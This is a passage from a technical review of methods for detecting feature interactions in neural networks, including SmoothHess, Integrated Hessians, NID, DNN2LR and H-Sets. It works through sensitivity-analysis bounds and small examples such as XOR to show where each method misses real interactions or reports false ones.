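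Torop and colleagues also object that SoftPlus smooths each hidden unit separately, which distorts the output unevenly. They trained a six-layer network to memorize a function equal to 5x₁x₂, 3x₁x₂, 12x₁x₂ and −10x₁x₂ in the four quadrants. At the origin, a score that gives equal weight to all directions should equal the coefficients' average, 2.5. The SoftPlus score passed through 2.5 only briefly as they varied β.

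Their own method, SmoothHess, smooths the output of the whole network. It replaces f(x) with the average of f over a cloud of points x + δ, where each entry of δ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mixed second derivative of this average is

(1/σ²) × average of δ₁ × ∂f(x + δ)/∂x₂.

The formula, a version of Stein's lemma from statistics, contains only first derivatives, so it works with the original ReLU network. If the slope in x₂ tends to be larger at points where x₁ has increased, the products have a positive average. If the slope does not depend on x₁, they average to zero. DNN2LR's interpretation inconsistency also measures how a gradient varies between points, but SmoothHess relates that variation to one particular input and so identifies the other input in the interaction.

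In the four-quadrant test, SmoothHess stayed close to 2.5 for all but the smallest clouds. To test whether the scores describe real classifiers, Torop and colleagues used the gradient and Hessian at an image to predict the output at nearby points. For a network trained on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, the mean squared error within a distance of 0.25 was 0.013 with smoothed gradients alone, 0.0021 with SoftPlus gradients and second derivatives, and 0.00098 with smoothed gradients and SmoothHess. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and distance, even though the team tried only three values of σ for it and more than 100 values of β for SoftPlus.

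The score still depends on the choice of σ. In the example, the score at (1,1) is 0.21 for σ = 0.5 and 0.003 for σ = 0.2, because the smaller cloud rarely reaches the kink. Unlike β, σ has a direct meaning. With d inputs, most points of the cloud lie about σ√d from the sample, so one can choose the size of the neighbourhood and calculate σ from it. Memory is a harder limit, because the matrix has about 10 billion entries for photographs of the size common in ImageNet, a large image collection.

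*Second Glance*, by Shahid, Rahulamathavan and Dogan, trains a second network to predict the gradients of the first, then differentiates the second network. The paper tests this on public bank marketing and income datasets, with five inputs each. It compares the signs of the second derivatives with those of interaction scores from SHAP, a method based on game theory, for a separate tree model. The signs agreed in 45.4% of cases on the bank marketing data and 50.4% on the income data. Random signs would agree about half the time on average, so the comparison gives no evidence that the method works. The paper treats the result as confirmation because it puts the probability of random signs matching half the time at only about 0.01%, but that is roughly the probability that 12 or 13 given signs all match.

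### Integrated Hessians

The Hessian at the input also misses interactions when the network saturates. For example, a network trained on XOR can be flat around all four corners and curve only between them. Janizek and colleagues address this by adding up derivatives along the line from a baseline x′ to the input x, as Integrated Gradients does for attributions.

They observe that the Integrated Gradients attribution of input i is itself a function of all the inputs. One can therefore apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to ask how much input j contributed to the attribution of input i. Differentiating the Integrated Gradients formula with respect to a different input xⱼ gives

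∂IGᵢ(x)/∂xⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ α ∂²f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα,

where the factor α appears because moving xⱼ by one unit moves the point on the line by only α. The second application evaluates this derivative at the points x′ + β(x − x′), integrates over β and multiplies by (xⱼ − x′ⱼ). Here β is a position on the line and has nothing to do with SoftPlus. At those points, xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes β(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), and α becomes αβ inside f. The result is the pair formula of Janizek and colleagues:

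Γᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ αβ ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ.

If i = j, there is an additional term with the first derivative, because xᵢ also appears in the factor in front of the integral.

For f = x₁x₂ at (1,1) with baseline (0,0), the second derivative is 1 and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ are both ¼. The Integrated Gradients attribution of x₁ is x₁x₂/2, and applying Integrated Gradients again divides it equally between the two inputs, so Γ₁₁ is also ¼, as is Γ₂₂. The four numbers sum to the output, 1, as the completeness property of Integrated Hessians requires. Under this property, the entries of the matrix sum to f(x) − f(x′), and each row sums to the Integrated Gradients attribution of its input.

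Completeness gives the scores a clear scale but does not guarantee a sensible division between main effects and interactions. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ₁₁ as the main effect of x₁ that remains after subtracting its interactions. In this example, x₁ has no effect while x₂ stays at its baseline of zero, since f(1,0) = f(0,0) = 0, yet half of the pure product's output is counted as main effects.

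The baseline also changes the score. With baseline (1,0), the factor x₁ − x′₁ is zero, and so is Γ₁₂. With baseline (−1,−1), both factors are 2, and Γ₁₂ is 1. The sample and the function are the same in all three cases, and the function's mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere. When no single baseline is natural, as with loan applicants, Janizek and colleagues average the scores over many baselines from the training data, a variant they call Expected Hessians.

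Integrated Hessians still needs SoftPlus in a ReLU network, but it is less sensitive to the amount of smoothing than the plain second derivative, as long as the line from the baseline crosses the kink. For f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1,1), with baseline (0,0), Γ₁₂ is 0.17 with a SoftPlus parameter of 10 and stays at about 0.17 as the curve gets sharper, while the plain second derivative goes to zero. A sharper curve requires more points on the line because the bend occupies a shorter stretch of it. For a network with a single SoftPlus unit and d inputs, Janizek and colleagues prove that the number of points needed for an error of ε grows no faster than dβ²/ε, where β is the SoftPlus parameter.

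This bound is Theorem 1 in both the 2020 version of Janizek and colleagues' paper and the 2021 journal version. Sarpong and Commey cite the theorem for a different claim, that Integrated Hessians is the only way to score second-order interactions consistently with the axioms of Integrated Gradients. Uniqueness is not part of the theorem. Janizek and colleagues show that Integrated Hessians satisfies a list of axioms, but this does not rule out other methods that satisfy them too.

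In practice, the scores summed to approximately the right total with fewer than 300 points, and often with about 50. With 100 inputs and 50 points, the method needs about 5,000 backward passes per sample, compared with one for DNN2LR. A graphics processor can run many of these passes in parallel, so in a timing test with 1,000 samples the method scaled better than several that evaluate the network separately for each pair. The Shapley Interaction Index averages four-point differences over different choices of which other inputs are present. Even with only 200 random choices, it would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours for 500 inputs.

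### Neural Interaction Detection

Neural Interaction Detection (NID), the method of Tsang and colleagues, uses no derivatives. It builds on their result that inputs can interact only if they feed into a common hidden unit, and for speed it considers only the first hidden layer. Each unit u in that layer contributes to the score of a pair:

score of inputs 1 and 2 = sum over units u of zᵤ × min(|wᵤ₁|, |wᵤ₂|).

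Here wᵤ₁ and wᵤ₂ are the unit's incoming weights from the two inputs, and zᵤ is an upper bound on how strongly the output can respond to the unit.

zᵤ is the sum, over all paths from the unit to the output, of the product of the absolute values of the weights along each path. Suppose unit A feeds two units in the second layer with weights 1 and −2, and both feed the output with weight 1. Then z is 1 + 2 = 3. The gradient's absolute value cannot exceed z, because the slope of ReLU is never more than 1, but it can be much smaller. In this example, the gradient is 1 if only the first second-layer unit is active, −2 if only the second is, and −1 if both are.

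Unit A, with z = 3 and incoming weights of 2 for income, 0.5 for debt and 0 for age, adds 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the score for (income, debt) and nothing to the other pairs. Unit B, with z = 1 and weights of 0.1, 1 and −3 for the same inputs, adds 0.1 to (income, debt), 0.1 to (income, age) and 1 to (debt, age). The final scores are 1.6 for (income, debt), 0.1 for (income, age) and 1 for (debt, age).

With the minimum, a unit contributes nothing to a pair if one of the two weights is zero. The arithmetic mean would still give (income, age) a high score from unit A. Tsang and colleagues also wanted a score that responds more to the smaller weight than to the larger one, because a large weight on one input alone creates no interaction. They compared six kinds of average on ten synthetic functions, and the minimum recovered the most true interactions before the first false one.

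NID ignores the data and the constants in each unit, so its scores don't depend on whether a unit ever reaches its kink. ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 100) both score 1, although the second is linear when both inputs are between −1 and 1. NID also adds up contributions that cancel in the output, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), which equals x₁ + x₂, scores 2. Janizek and colleagues, whose own method depends only on the function a network computes, criticize NID because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

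How the network is trained therefore matters more for NID than for methods based on derivatives. Tsang and colleagues train with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. In one variant, they also give each input its own small network and add the outputs of these networks to the main network's output. The small networks can learn main effects, including curved ones, that might otherwise leave large weights in the shared units and look like interactions. NID also requires a single weight between each input and each unit. In a network with embeddings of ten numbers, as in DNN2LR, each field has ten weights per unit, which would first have to be combined.

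For larger combinations, NID avoids an exhaustive search. At each unit, it sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and considers only the top two, the top three, and so on. With 100 inputs and the 140 first-layer units that Tsang and colleagues use, this gives at most 13,860 candidates. A triple can then rank above its own pairs, which is impossible when DNN2LR counts how often fields pass together. Suppose three units with z = 1 each give the same three inputs weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.8, rotated so that each input gets each weight once. Each pair is in the top two at only one unit and scores 0.9, while the triple is in the top three at all three units and scores 2.4. However, the triple may be false. Tsang and colleagues report difficulties with functions such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, in which all three pairs interact but the triple does not.

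The result is a ranking, and the remaining question is how many of its entries to accept. Tsang and colleagues answer it by building a second model, a sum of small networks:

prediction = sum of g(single input) over all inputs + sum of g′(inputs in the interaction) over the accepted interactions.

The procedure starts with a model that has no interactions and adds them in order of rank until the model predicts validation data as well as the original network. For California house prices, with eight inputs, the first interaction added was between longitude and latitude, and the median number needed was two. For hourly bicycle rentals, with 12 inputs, the median was 12 interactions, with an average of 4.7 inputs each.

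This cutoff has an advantage over a fixed number of candidates because it depends on whether the interactions improve predictions. It works less well when the ranking begins with a very large combination of inputs. In a task that used 16 measurements to distinguish the letters A to M from N to Z, the procedure stopped after one interaction among all 16. A model with such a term can represent any function of the inputs, so its accuracy doesn't show which smaller groups interact.

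### Aggregation and thresholds in newer methods

In *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis*, Najafi, Luo and Liu (2025) use first and second derivatives to compute four numbers for each input. Impact is the average absolute gradient, and volatility is the variance of the gradient across samples. Non-linearity is the average absolute second derivative with respect to the input itself. The interaction score is the sum of the average absolute mixed derivatives with each other input. The method replaces ReLU with SoftPlus for the calculation and rescales all inputs to a common range.

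Volatility responds to curved main effects, as does the version of interpretation inconsistency that averages gradients over a whole field. Najafi and colleagues give an example with simulated loan data, in which the debt-to-income ratio has a curved effect and the riskiness of the loan's purpose interacts with the number of recent credit inquiries.

| Input | Volatility | Non-linearity | Interaction |
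|---|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio | 4.07 | 6.94 | 0.32 |
| Riskiness of loan purpose | 2.45 | 0.66 | 6.90 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.19 | 0.56 | 5.34 |
| Employment stability | 0.26 | 0.14 | 2.04 |

The debt ratio has the highest volatility and the lowest interaction score, so a ranking by volatility would put the wrong input first. Najafi and colleagues added the square of the debt ratio and the product of the two interacting inputs to a linear regression, which raised the share of variance it explained from 1% to 70%. The interaction score sums an input's interactions with all its partners, so identifying the pair requires looking at the individual entries of the averaged Hessian.

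They also tracked the scores during training on another simulated loan dataset. The scores for the two inputs that interact by design stayed near zero for about 60 passes through the data, then rose sharply along with the network's accuracy. If training stops too early, detection can therefore miss interactions that the network would have learned later.

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian to find groups of pixels that interact in an image classifier. The method starts from the pixel with the largest Integrated Gradients attribution in a region of the image and computes that pixel's row of the Hessian. It adds to the group every pixel whose mixed derivative with the starting pixel exceeds 0.5, then repeats this from each added pixel until the group reaches a maximum size of 2,000 or 3,000 pixels.

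This procedure can group pixels that do not interact. For f = x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, it begins with x₁, adds x₂, and then adds x₃ because x₃ interacts with x₂. The group then contains all three, although x₁ and x₃ do not interact.

The threshold causes a more serious problem. In the definition, the description of the procedure and the pseudocode, Mehrotra and colleagues compare the signed derivative, rather than its absolute value, with 0.5. They say that Friedman and Popescu test whether the average mixed derivative is greater than zero, but the original test averages the square of the derivative, which is positive for interactions of either sign. An implementation that follows the 0.5 rule as written discards every negative interaction, however strong. Negative interactions are typical of inputs that can substitute for each other. If either of two patches of fur is enough for a network to recognize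 a dog, the output is 1 with one or both patches and 0 with neither, so the four-point difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Applying the threshold to the absolute value would keep such pairs.

Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that saturation can make the Hessian too small, so they do not use it to measure a group's importance. But a flat region also pushes the derivatives below the threshold, so the method can fail to detect the interaction. They also found SoftPlus noisy and replace ReLU with a different function. The formula they print approximates the slope of ReLU rather than ReLU itself, because it approaches 1 for large inputs instead of growing with them, and it jumps from 1 to 0 at zero.

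| Method | What it combines | How it selects interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DNN2LR | Counts of samples in which several fields have high scores | Keeps the most frequent combinations, then those that raise prediction AUC |
| Hessian in groups, Cui and colleagues | Signed derivatives within groups of samples, then absolute values | Mean score more than two standard deviations above zero |
| T-NID, Lerman and colleagues | Derivatives at four samples | Ranking |
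| SmoothHess, Torop and colleagues | Gradients at random points near one sample | No rule; gives the full matrix |
| Integrated Hessians, Janizek and colleagues | Second derivatives between a baseline and one sample | No rule; gives the full matrix |
| NID, Tsang and colleagues | Weights at all first-layer units | Adds interactions until an additive model matches the network |
| Curvature analysis, Najafi and colleagues | Absolute derivatives over samples, then over partners | Ranking of inputs |
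| H-Sets, Mehrotra and colleagues | Nothing; uses one image | Signed derivative above 0.5 |

A fixed threshold such as 0.5 also depends on the units of the inputs. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 instead of from 0 to 255, the same network's mixed derivatives are 255² = 65,025 times larger. Rescaling all inputs by the same factor doesn't affect a ranking, but rescaling only one input can. Measuring income in thousands of euros instead of euros multiplies all of its mixed derivatives by 1,000 and leaves those between other inputs unchanged. NID has the same problem because the weights for income also change by that factor. Analysts should therefore standardize the inputs before using either kind of score. Integrated Hessians avoids the problem by multiplying each derivative by the two inputs' distances from the baseline, which cancels the units.

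## What the mathematics shows about missed and invented interactions

When a function has a short formula, we can work out by hand which inputs interact and compare the answer with each score. Five such functions show different ways a score can miss a real interaction or indicate a false one. In most of them, every field has two features, each embedding is a single number, either −1 or 1, and all combinations of values are equally common.

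### Effects that cancel across samples

For f = e₁e₂, the gradient for field 1 is e₂, which averages to zero, as does the gradient for a field that has no effect. Averaging signed gradients would therefore miss both fields, although together they determine the output.

Engineers met this problem when screening the inputs of slow computer simulations. *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (Kucherenko and Iooss, 2014) describes the Morris method, which changes one input by a fixed step at many random points and records the change in the output per unit of input. The method originally used the mean and standard deviation of these changes. Increases and decreases cancel in the mean, so Campolongo and colleagues later replaced the mean with the mean of the absolute values.

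Absolute values and squares prevent the cancellation, but neither alone identifies an interaction. The average squared gradient for field 1 is 1 for both e₁e₂ and e₁ + e₂, although e₁ + e₂ has no interaction. One has to subtract the average gradient before squaring. Even then, as Kucherenko and Iooss note for the standard deviation in the Morris method, a large value can come from an interaction or from a curved effect of one input. DNN2LR avoids both problems because it subtracts a separate average for each feature.

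Mixed second derivatives can cancel in the same way, so Cui and colleagues average them within groups of similar samples before taking absolute values.

Averaging squared scores gives more weight to interactions that are strong in a few samples than averaging absolute values does. Suppose one field's contribution deviates from its average by 1 in every hundredth sample and by 0 in the rest, while another's deviates by 0.1 in every sample. The mean absolute deviations are 0.01 and 0.1, but the mean squares are both 0.01.

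### Effects that cancel between hidden units

Let x₁ and x₂ be continuous inputs between −1 and 1, and let a network compute

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

NID ignores the signs of the weights, so it gives this pair a score of 2 even though f equals x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction. The gradient of the whole output correctly shows none. When x₁ + x₂ is positive, only the first unit is active and the slope in x₁ is 1. When the sum is negative, only the second unit is active, and its two minus signs cancel, so the slope is again 1. The gradient is constant, so the interpretation inconsistency is zero.

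In a trained network, the cancellation is rarely perfect. If the second unit has an outgoing weight of −0.98 instead of −1, the slope is 1 on one side and 0.98 on the other, which creates a real but tiny interaction. The average inconsistency for any value of x₁ is at most 0.0001, while NID's score is 1.98.

The penalty that Tsang and colleagues put on absolute weights does not remove this false positive by itself. The two shared units have incoming weights that add up to 4 in absolute value and outgoing weights that add up to 2, for a total of 6. Keeping the inputs apart would take four units,

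ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂),

with a total of 8, so the penalty favours the version that NID gets wrong. The effective remedy is their variant with a small additional network for each input. The penalty does not apply to these small networks, so they can take over x₁ and x₂ at no cost and the shared weights can shrink to zero. But this requires training the network in that way from the start, which does not help someone who has to examine a network already in use.

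Other scores based on the size of the weights have the same weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020) present a method called PID in *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks*. PID adds a network's connections one by one, from the largest absolute weight to the smallest. A group of inputs scores highly if it is connected to the output early and stays separate from other inputs for a long time. They prove that small changes in the weights change the scores only slightly. This stability is useful, but it does not make the scores correct. In this example, PID also discards the signs and reports the pair, and it would still do so after a small change in the weights.

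If the inputs can only be −1 or 1, gradients can make this additive function appear to contain an interaction. In half of the samples, x₁ + x₂ is exactly zero, where ReLU's slope is undefined and software usually sets it to zero. Backpropagation then gives a gradient of 1 at (1,1) and (−1,−1) and 0 at the other two corners. The average for each feature is 0.5, so every inconsistency is 0.25. Trained weights are rarely such round numbers, but the problem can arise in small hand-built examples.

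### Real interactions with the wrong partners

The function

f = e₁e₂ + e₃e₄

has two interacting pairs. The local interpretations of fields 1 and 2 are both e₁e₂, those of fields 3 and 4 are both e₃e₄, and all four average to zero for every feature. Each field therefore has an inconsistency of 1 in each of the 16 possible samples. When DNN2LR counts which fields pass together, all six pairs get a count of 16, although only two of them are real. The four triples and the quadruple also get 16, so 11 combinations tie for first place.

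The later logistic regression can filter out the false pairs. Suppose the outcome is binary with f as its logit, and all six pairs are candidates. Among samples with any given values of e₁ and e₃, positive and negative values of f are equally common, so the cross features of fields 1 and 3 get weights of zero in balanced data. The same holds for the other three false pairs. Adding these four pairs leaves the prediction AUC unchanged, so the selection step drops them. It keeps (1, 2) and (3, 4) because each raises the AUC.

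This works less well once the list includes larger combinations. Liu and colleagues keep two or three times as many candidates as there are fields (eight or 12 here), and 12 is enough to include all the tied combinations. The quadruple has a separate weight for each of the 16 samples, so it can represent f by itself. Because the regression penalizes squared weights, it spreads each interaction over all the candidates that can represent it, and the quadruple receives a small multiple of f. AUC depends only on the order of the predictions, so the quadruple alone ranks the samples as well as f does, whereas each real pair captures only half of f. The selection takes the quadruple first and then stops, because nothing can improve the ranking. The final model predicts well, but its list contains a nonexistent four-way interaction and omits both real pairs. With ten features per field, the quadruple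 would need 10,000 weights and would usually fit new data worse than the pairs, so the risk is greatest for fields with few values.

To find the true pairs, a reader can test the shortlisted fields directly. With each field in a pair set to −1 or 1, the four-point difference is 4 for fields 1 and 2 and 0 for fields 1 and 3. The mixed derivatives are 1 and 0 respectively, so they distinguish the pairs equally well.

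The gradients that DNN2LR has already computed also show which fields interact, but squaring and thresholding discard that information. Before squaring, the deviations of fields 1 and 2 are equal in every sample, so their product is always 1. The deviations of fields 1 and 3 are unrelated, and their product averages to zero. If the fields are independent and take the values −1 and 1, and the function is a sum of products, then the average product of two fields' deviations equals the sum of the squared coefficients of all the terms that contain both fields. A trained network is not exactly such a function between its data points, so this average would be only an approximate guide to its interactions.

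Methods based on weights can also miss an interacting pair. Liu, Wang and colleagues give the example x₁^x₂ + x₃x₄/1000. If PID used only connections to the output, x₃ could be grouped with the strong pair x₁ and x₂ before it was grouped with x₄, and the pair (x₃, x₄) would never become a candidate. PID therefore generates candidates separately at each hidden unit, so a unit that mainly combines x₃ and x₄ can still produce that pair as a candidate.

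### One strong interaction and thousands of weak ones

Among 100 independent fields, let fields 1 and 2 interact with a coefficient of 1, and let the other 98 interact in every possible pair with a coefficient of 0.01:

f = e₁e₂ + 0.01 × (sum of eᵢeⱼ over all 4,753 pairs of fields 3 to 100).

The products are uncorrelated, so the variance of f is the sum of the squared coefficients, 1 + 4,753 × 0.0001 = 1.475. The weak pairs together account for 0.475 of this, or 32%, although each accounts for less than 0.01%.

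Fields 1 and 2 have an inconsistency of 1 in every sample. The local interpretation of a weak field is 0.01 times its own value times the sum of the other 97 weak fields. Its inconsistency averages 0.0097 and cannot exceed 0.94, even if all 98 weak fields have the same value. The entries of fields 1 and 2 are therefore the largest, and they make up 2% of the matrix, so with η at 1% the quantile is 1. These entries all pass because they equal the quantile, and every weak entry fails.

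At 5% the threshold falls to 0.0441, and some weak entries pass. They pass together because their scores all depend on nearly the same sum. All 98 weak fields pass in the 3.3% of samples where this sum is far enough from zero, exactly 39 pass in another 2.1%, and none pass in the rest. Fields 1 and 2 always pass, which gives the following counts, where i and j are weak fields.

| Combination | How many exist | Real interaction | Samples in which all its fields pass |
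|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | Yes | 100% |
| (1, i) and (2, i) | 196 | No | 4.2% |
| (1, 2, i) | 98 | No | 4.2% |
| (i, j) | 4,753 | Yes | 3.7% |
| (1, i, j), (2, i, j) and (1, 2, i, j) | 14,259 | No | 3.7% |

A weak field that passes is always counted with fields 1 and 2, but only sometimes with any particular weak partner. Its false pairs with fields 1 and 2 therefore rank at least as high as its true pairs, whatever the threshold. Apart from random variation in the counts, a list of 200 candidates contains (1, 2) and 199 false pairs. A list of 300 has room for only five pairs of weak fields, and about one of those will be a true pair.

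For prediction, it is reasonable to leave out any single weak pair, since adding it would not noticeably improve a model, but leaving them all out causes a noticeable loss. A regression with the cross features of fields 1 and 2 explains 68% of the variance of f. Comparing this with the network's performance would show that something is missing, but not which fields are responsible.

A single new input could also replace all 4,753 weak pairs. If S is the sum of the 98 weak fields, the pairs contribute 0.005 × (S² − 98) to f, so S² would capture their whole effect. DNN2LR cannot find S² because it only builds combinations of up to four fields.

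Mixed derivatives would rank the pairs correctly, with 1 for (1, 2), 0.01 for every weak pair and 0 for every false one, if the network has learned these small coefficients accurately. The average products of deviations also rank them correctly in principle, with values of 1, 0.0001 and 0. But with 20,000 samples, the random error is about 0.00012 for a weak pair and 0.0007 for a false pair that includes field 1, so the weak pairs would be indistinguishable from noise.

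### Inputs that move together

Now let f = x₁x₂, where each input is −1 or 1 and x₂ equals x₁ in every sample. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which is 1 whenever x₁ = 1 and −1 whenever x₁ = −1. Every gradient equals the average for its feature value, so all the inconsistencies are zero and DNN2LR misses the interaction.

The error depends on how closely the inputs are related. The average inconsistency is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the inputs. If they differ in a random 5% of samples, ρ is 0.9 and the average inconsistency is 0.19 instead of 1. The score is 0.01 in the 95% of samples where the inputs agree and 3.61 in the 5% where they differ. DNN2LR could still find the pair from the samples where they differ, if the validation data contain enough of them and the network has learned them well.

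With perfect dependence, the method has arguably lost nothing that matters for these data, because the output is 1 in every sample and no cross feature could improve the predictions. The interaction exists in the network's formula but would show up only in a sample where the two inputs differ. The four-point difference includes two such samples and correctly gives 4, but a real network has never been trained on them, so its outputs there may be arbitrary.

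Mixed derivatives detect the interaction even at the existing samples, but the result depends on which formula the network learned. As in the earlier example of income and tax paid, a network that computes x₁² would predict these data equally well, but its mixed derivative is 0 instead of 1. Only new data in which the two inputs vary separately could show which formula is right.

### A bound on what mixed derivatives can miss

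If the inputs are independent, a small mixed derivative provides a guarantee based on sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs affects its output. One can write any function of such inputs with finite variance as a constant plus main effects, pair terms, triple terms and so on, so that each term averages to zero over each of its inputs. The terms are then uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of the output.

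The interaction variance of x₁ and x₂ is the total variance of all terms that contain both, including triples and larger terms. *Total interaction index* shows that one can also obtain it by fixing the remaining inputs, computing the variance of the pair's interaction, and averaging over the fixed values. Roustant, Fruth and colleagues (2014), in *Crossed-derivative based sensitivity measures for interaction screening*, give an upper bound for it:

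interaction variance of x₁ and x₂ ≤ C₁ × C₂ × average of (∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂)².

C₁ and C₂ depend only on how the two inputs are distributed. For a normal distribution, C is the variance, and for a uniform distribution between a and b it is (b − a)²/π². Friedman and Popescu compare the average on the right with zero, and the bound shows that this average also limits how large the interaction can be.

The proof applies a Poincaré inequality twice. Under this inequality, if a function of one input averages to zero, its mean square is at most C times the mean square of its slope. The part of f made up of all terms that contain both x₁ and x₂ averages to zero over x₁, so its mean square is at most C₁ times that of its slope in x₁. That slope averages to zero over x₂, so its mean square is at most C₂ times that of the mixed derivative. The other terms of f do not contain both inputs, so their mixed derivative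 is zero, and the mixed derivative of this part equals that of f.

For the function x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs, the interaction variance and its upper bound are both 1. With uniform inputs between −1 and 1, the interaction variance is 0.111 and the bound is 0.164. Roustant's *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures for interactions* describes a test function with six inputs, in which six of the 15 pairs interact. The bound was zero for the nine pairs that don't interact and between 2 and 2.4 times too high for the six that do.

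A small bound therefore makes it safe to discard a pair, but a large one does not show that the interaction is large. Roustant warns explicitly against using the bound to rank interactions. Suppose four standard normal inputs enter the function

x₁x₂ + 0.2 × sin(10x₃) × sin(10x₄).

The interaction variances are 1 for the first pair and 0.01 for the second, but the bounds are 1 and 100 because the second term, though small, changes very quickly. Lamboni (2019), in *Integral equalities and inequalities*, also notes that such bounds can be too high to be useful, especially for interactions. To tighten them, he weights the squared derivatives by where each sample lies in the input's range. For uniform inputs, the weight falls to zero at both ends of the range, and applying it to both inputs of x₁x₂ reduces the bound from 0.164 to the exact interaction variance.

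The guarantee also covers only one pair at a time. If the fields in the example with thousands of weak interactions were standard normal instead of binary, the bound for each weak pair would be exactly 0.0001. Any one of these pairs could be discarded safely, but discarding all of them would lose 32% of the variance. Screening whole fields first would not help, because each weak field is involved in only 0.7% of the output variance. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss (2016), in *Poincaré inequalities on intervals*, suggest 5% as a possible limit below which an input is unimportant, and a screen using that limit would discard all 98 weak fields.

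Three assumptions restrict the use of the bound for neural networks:

- The inputs must be independent, because otherwise the variances of the terms no longer add up. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* makes the same point about the corresponding bound for single inputs. *On weighted Poincaré inequalities for multivariate Liouville distributions* (2026) extends this line of work to a family of distributions in which inputs can depend on one another.
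- Each input must vary over a range without gaps. Roustant, Barthe and Iooss give the example of an input that lies either between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3, and a function that is 0 on the first interval and 1 on the second. The slope is zero wherever there are data, but the function varies, so no constant C can work. Binary inputs have the same problem, as do DNN2LR's embeddings, which are separate points.
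- The slope in one input must not jump as the other input changes. In a ReLU network it does.

The formula can fail when the last assumption does not hold. For ReLU(x₁ + x₂) with uniform inputs between −1 and 1, the variance is 10/45. The two main effects account for 4/45 each, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 2/45, or 20% of the variance. But the mixed derivative is zero wherever it exists, so the formula would wrongly limit the interaction variance to zero. Lamboni remarks that his derivative formulas remain suitable for continuous functions that are differentiable almost everywhere. This function is a counterexample, because his formula for the interaction variance would also give zero.

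Replacing ReLU with SoftPlus makes the bound valid for the smoothed network, but the bound grows with β, the sharpness of the curve. In this example, it is about 0.13 for β = 10, roughly three times the true interaction variance. For β = 100 it is 1.4, which is six times the variance of the whole output and too large to be informative.

Four-point differences avoid both the gaps and the kinks. To use Roustant's formula, we draw a second random value for each of the two inputs, compute the four-point difference between the old and new values, and average its square over many samples. A quarter of this average is the interaction variance itself, for both binary inputs and ReLU networks. *Interactions and computer experiments* points out that the individual differences also show where the interaction is strongest and whether it is positive or negative, without further evaluations of the network.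 For 100 inputs, scoring all pairs takes 5,051 network evaluations per sample, compared with 101 gradient evaluations for the mixed derivatives. The formula still assumes independent inputs. When they are dependent, the random draws produce combinations that never occur in the data.

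## Experiments on AND, OR, XNOR and XOR

The smallest functions with an interaction have two inputs that are each 0 or 1. Only four different samples exist, so one can check any score by hand. AND is 1 when both inputs are 1, and OR is 1 when at least one of them is. XNOR, the negation of XOR, is 1 when the inputs are equal.

| | AND | OR | XNOR | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
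| Output at (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Four-point difference | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| Share of output variance due to the interaction | 33% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

All four functions contain an interaction. If the four samples are equally common, the interaction accounts for a third of the variance in AND and OR, and the main effects account for the rest. XOR and XNOR have no main effects, so the interaction accounts for all of their variance.

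### The DNN2LR test

Liu and colleagues trained a network on each function until its prediction AUC reached 1.0. They then computed the interpretation inconsistency of both fields in all four samples. Each row below gives one field's scores.

| Function and field | Sample (0,0) | Sample (0,1) | Sample (1,0) | Sample (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND, first field | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
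| AND, second field | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 |
| OR, first field | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 |
| OR, second field | 0.0002 | 0.0008 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| XNOR, first field | 0.0322 | 0.0030 | 0.0021 | 0.0139 |
| XNOR, second field | 0.0155 | 0.0046 | 0.0023 | 0.0163 |
| XOR, first field | 0.0049 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0026 |
| XOR, second field | 0.0042 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.0056 |

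The mean score is 0.00004 for AND, 0.0003 for OR, 0.0112 for XNOR and 0.0024 for XOR.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the two fields should be crossed for XNOR and XOR but not for AND and OR. Their reason is that AND and OR are linearly separable, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs can separate the cases that output one from those that output zero. For AND, the sum of the inputs exceeds 1.5 only at (1,1), and for OR it exceeds 0.5 everywhere except at (0,0). No weighted sum can do this for XOR. In any weighted sum plus a constant, the values at (0,0) and (1,1) have the same total as those at (0,1) and (1,0), but XOR would need the first two values to be negative and the other two positive.

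Linear separability is the right criterion for deciding whether a logistic regression needs a cross feature, but a linearly separable function can still contain an interaction. A detector of interactions in the output should flag all four functions. DNN2LR's low scores for AND and OR therefore suit its purpose, but would mislead anyone who wants a list of the network's interactions. For example, a model that approves a loan only if the applicant has both a steady income and a clean credit record computes an AND, so that pair of inputs would get a low score.

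The experiment also tests only the score, not the rest of the procedure. Two fields and four samples give eight scores, so a threshold set at the top 5% keeps only the largest. DNN2LR counts a pair only when both fields pass the threshold in the same sample, so it would not propose the pair even for XOR.

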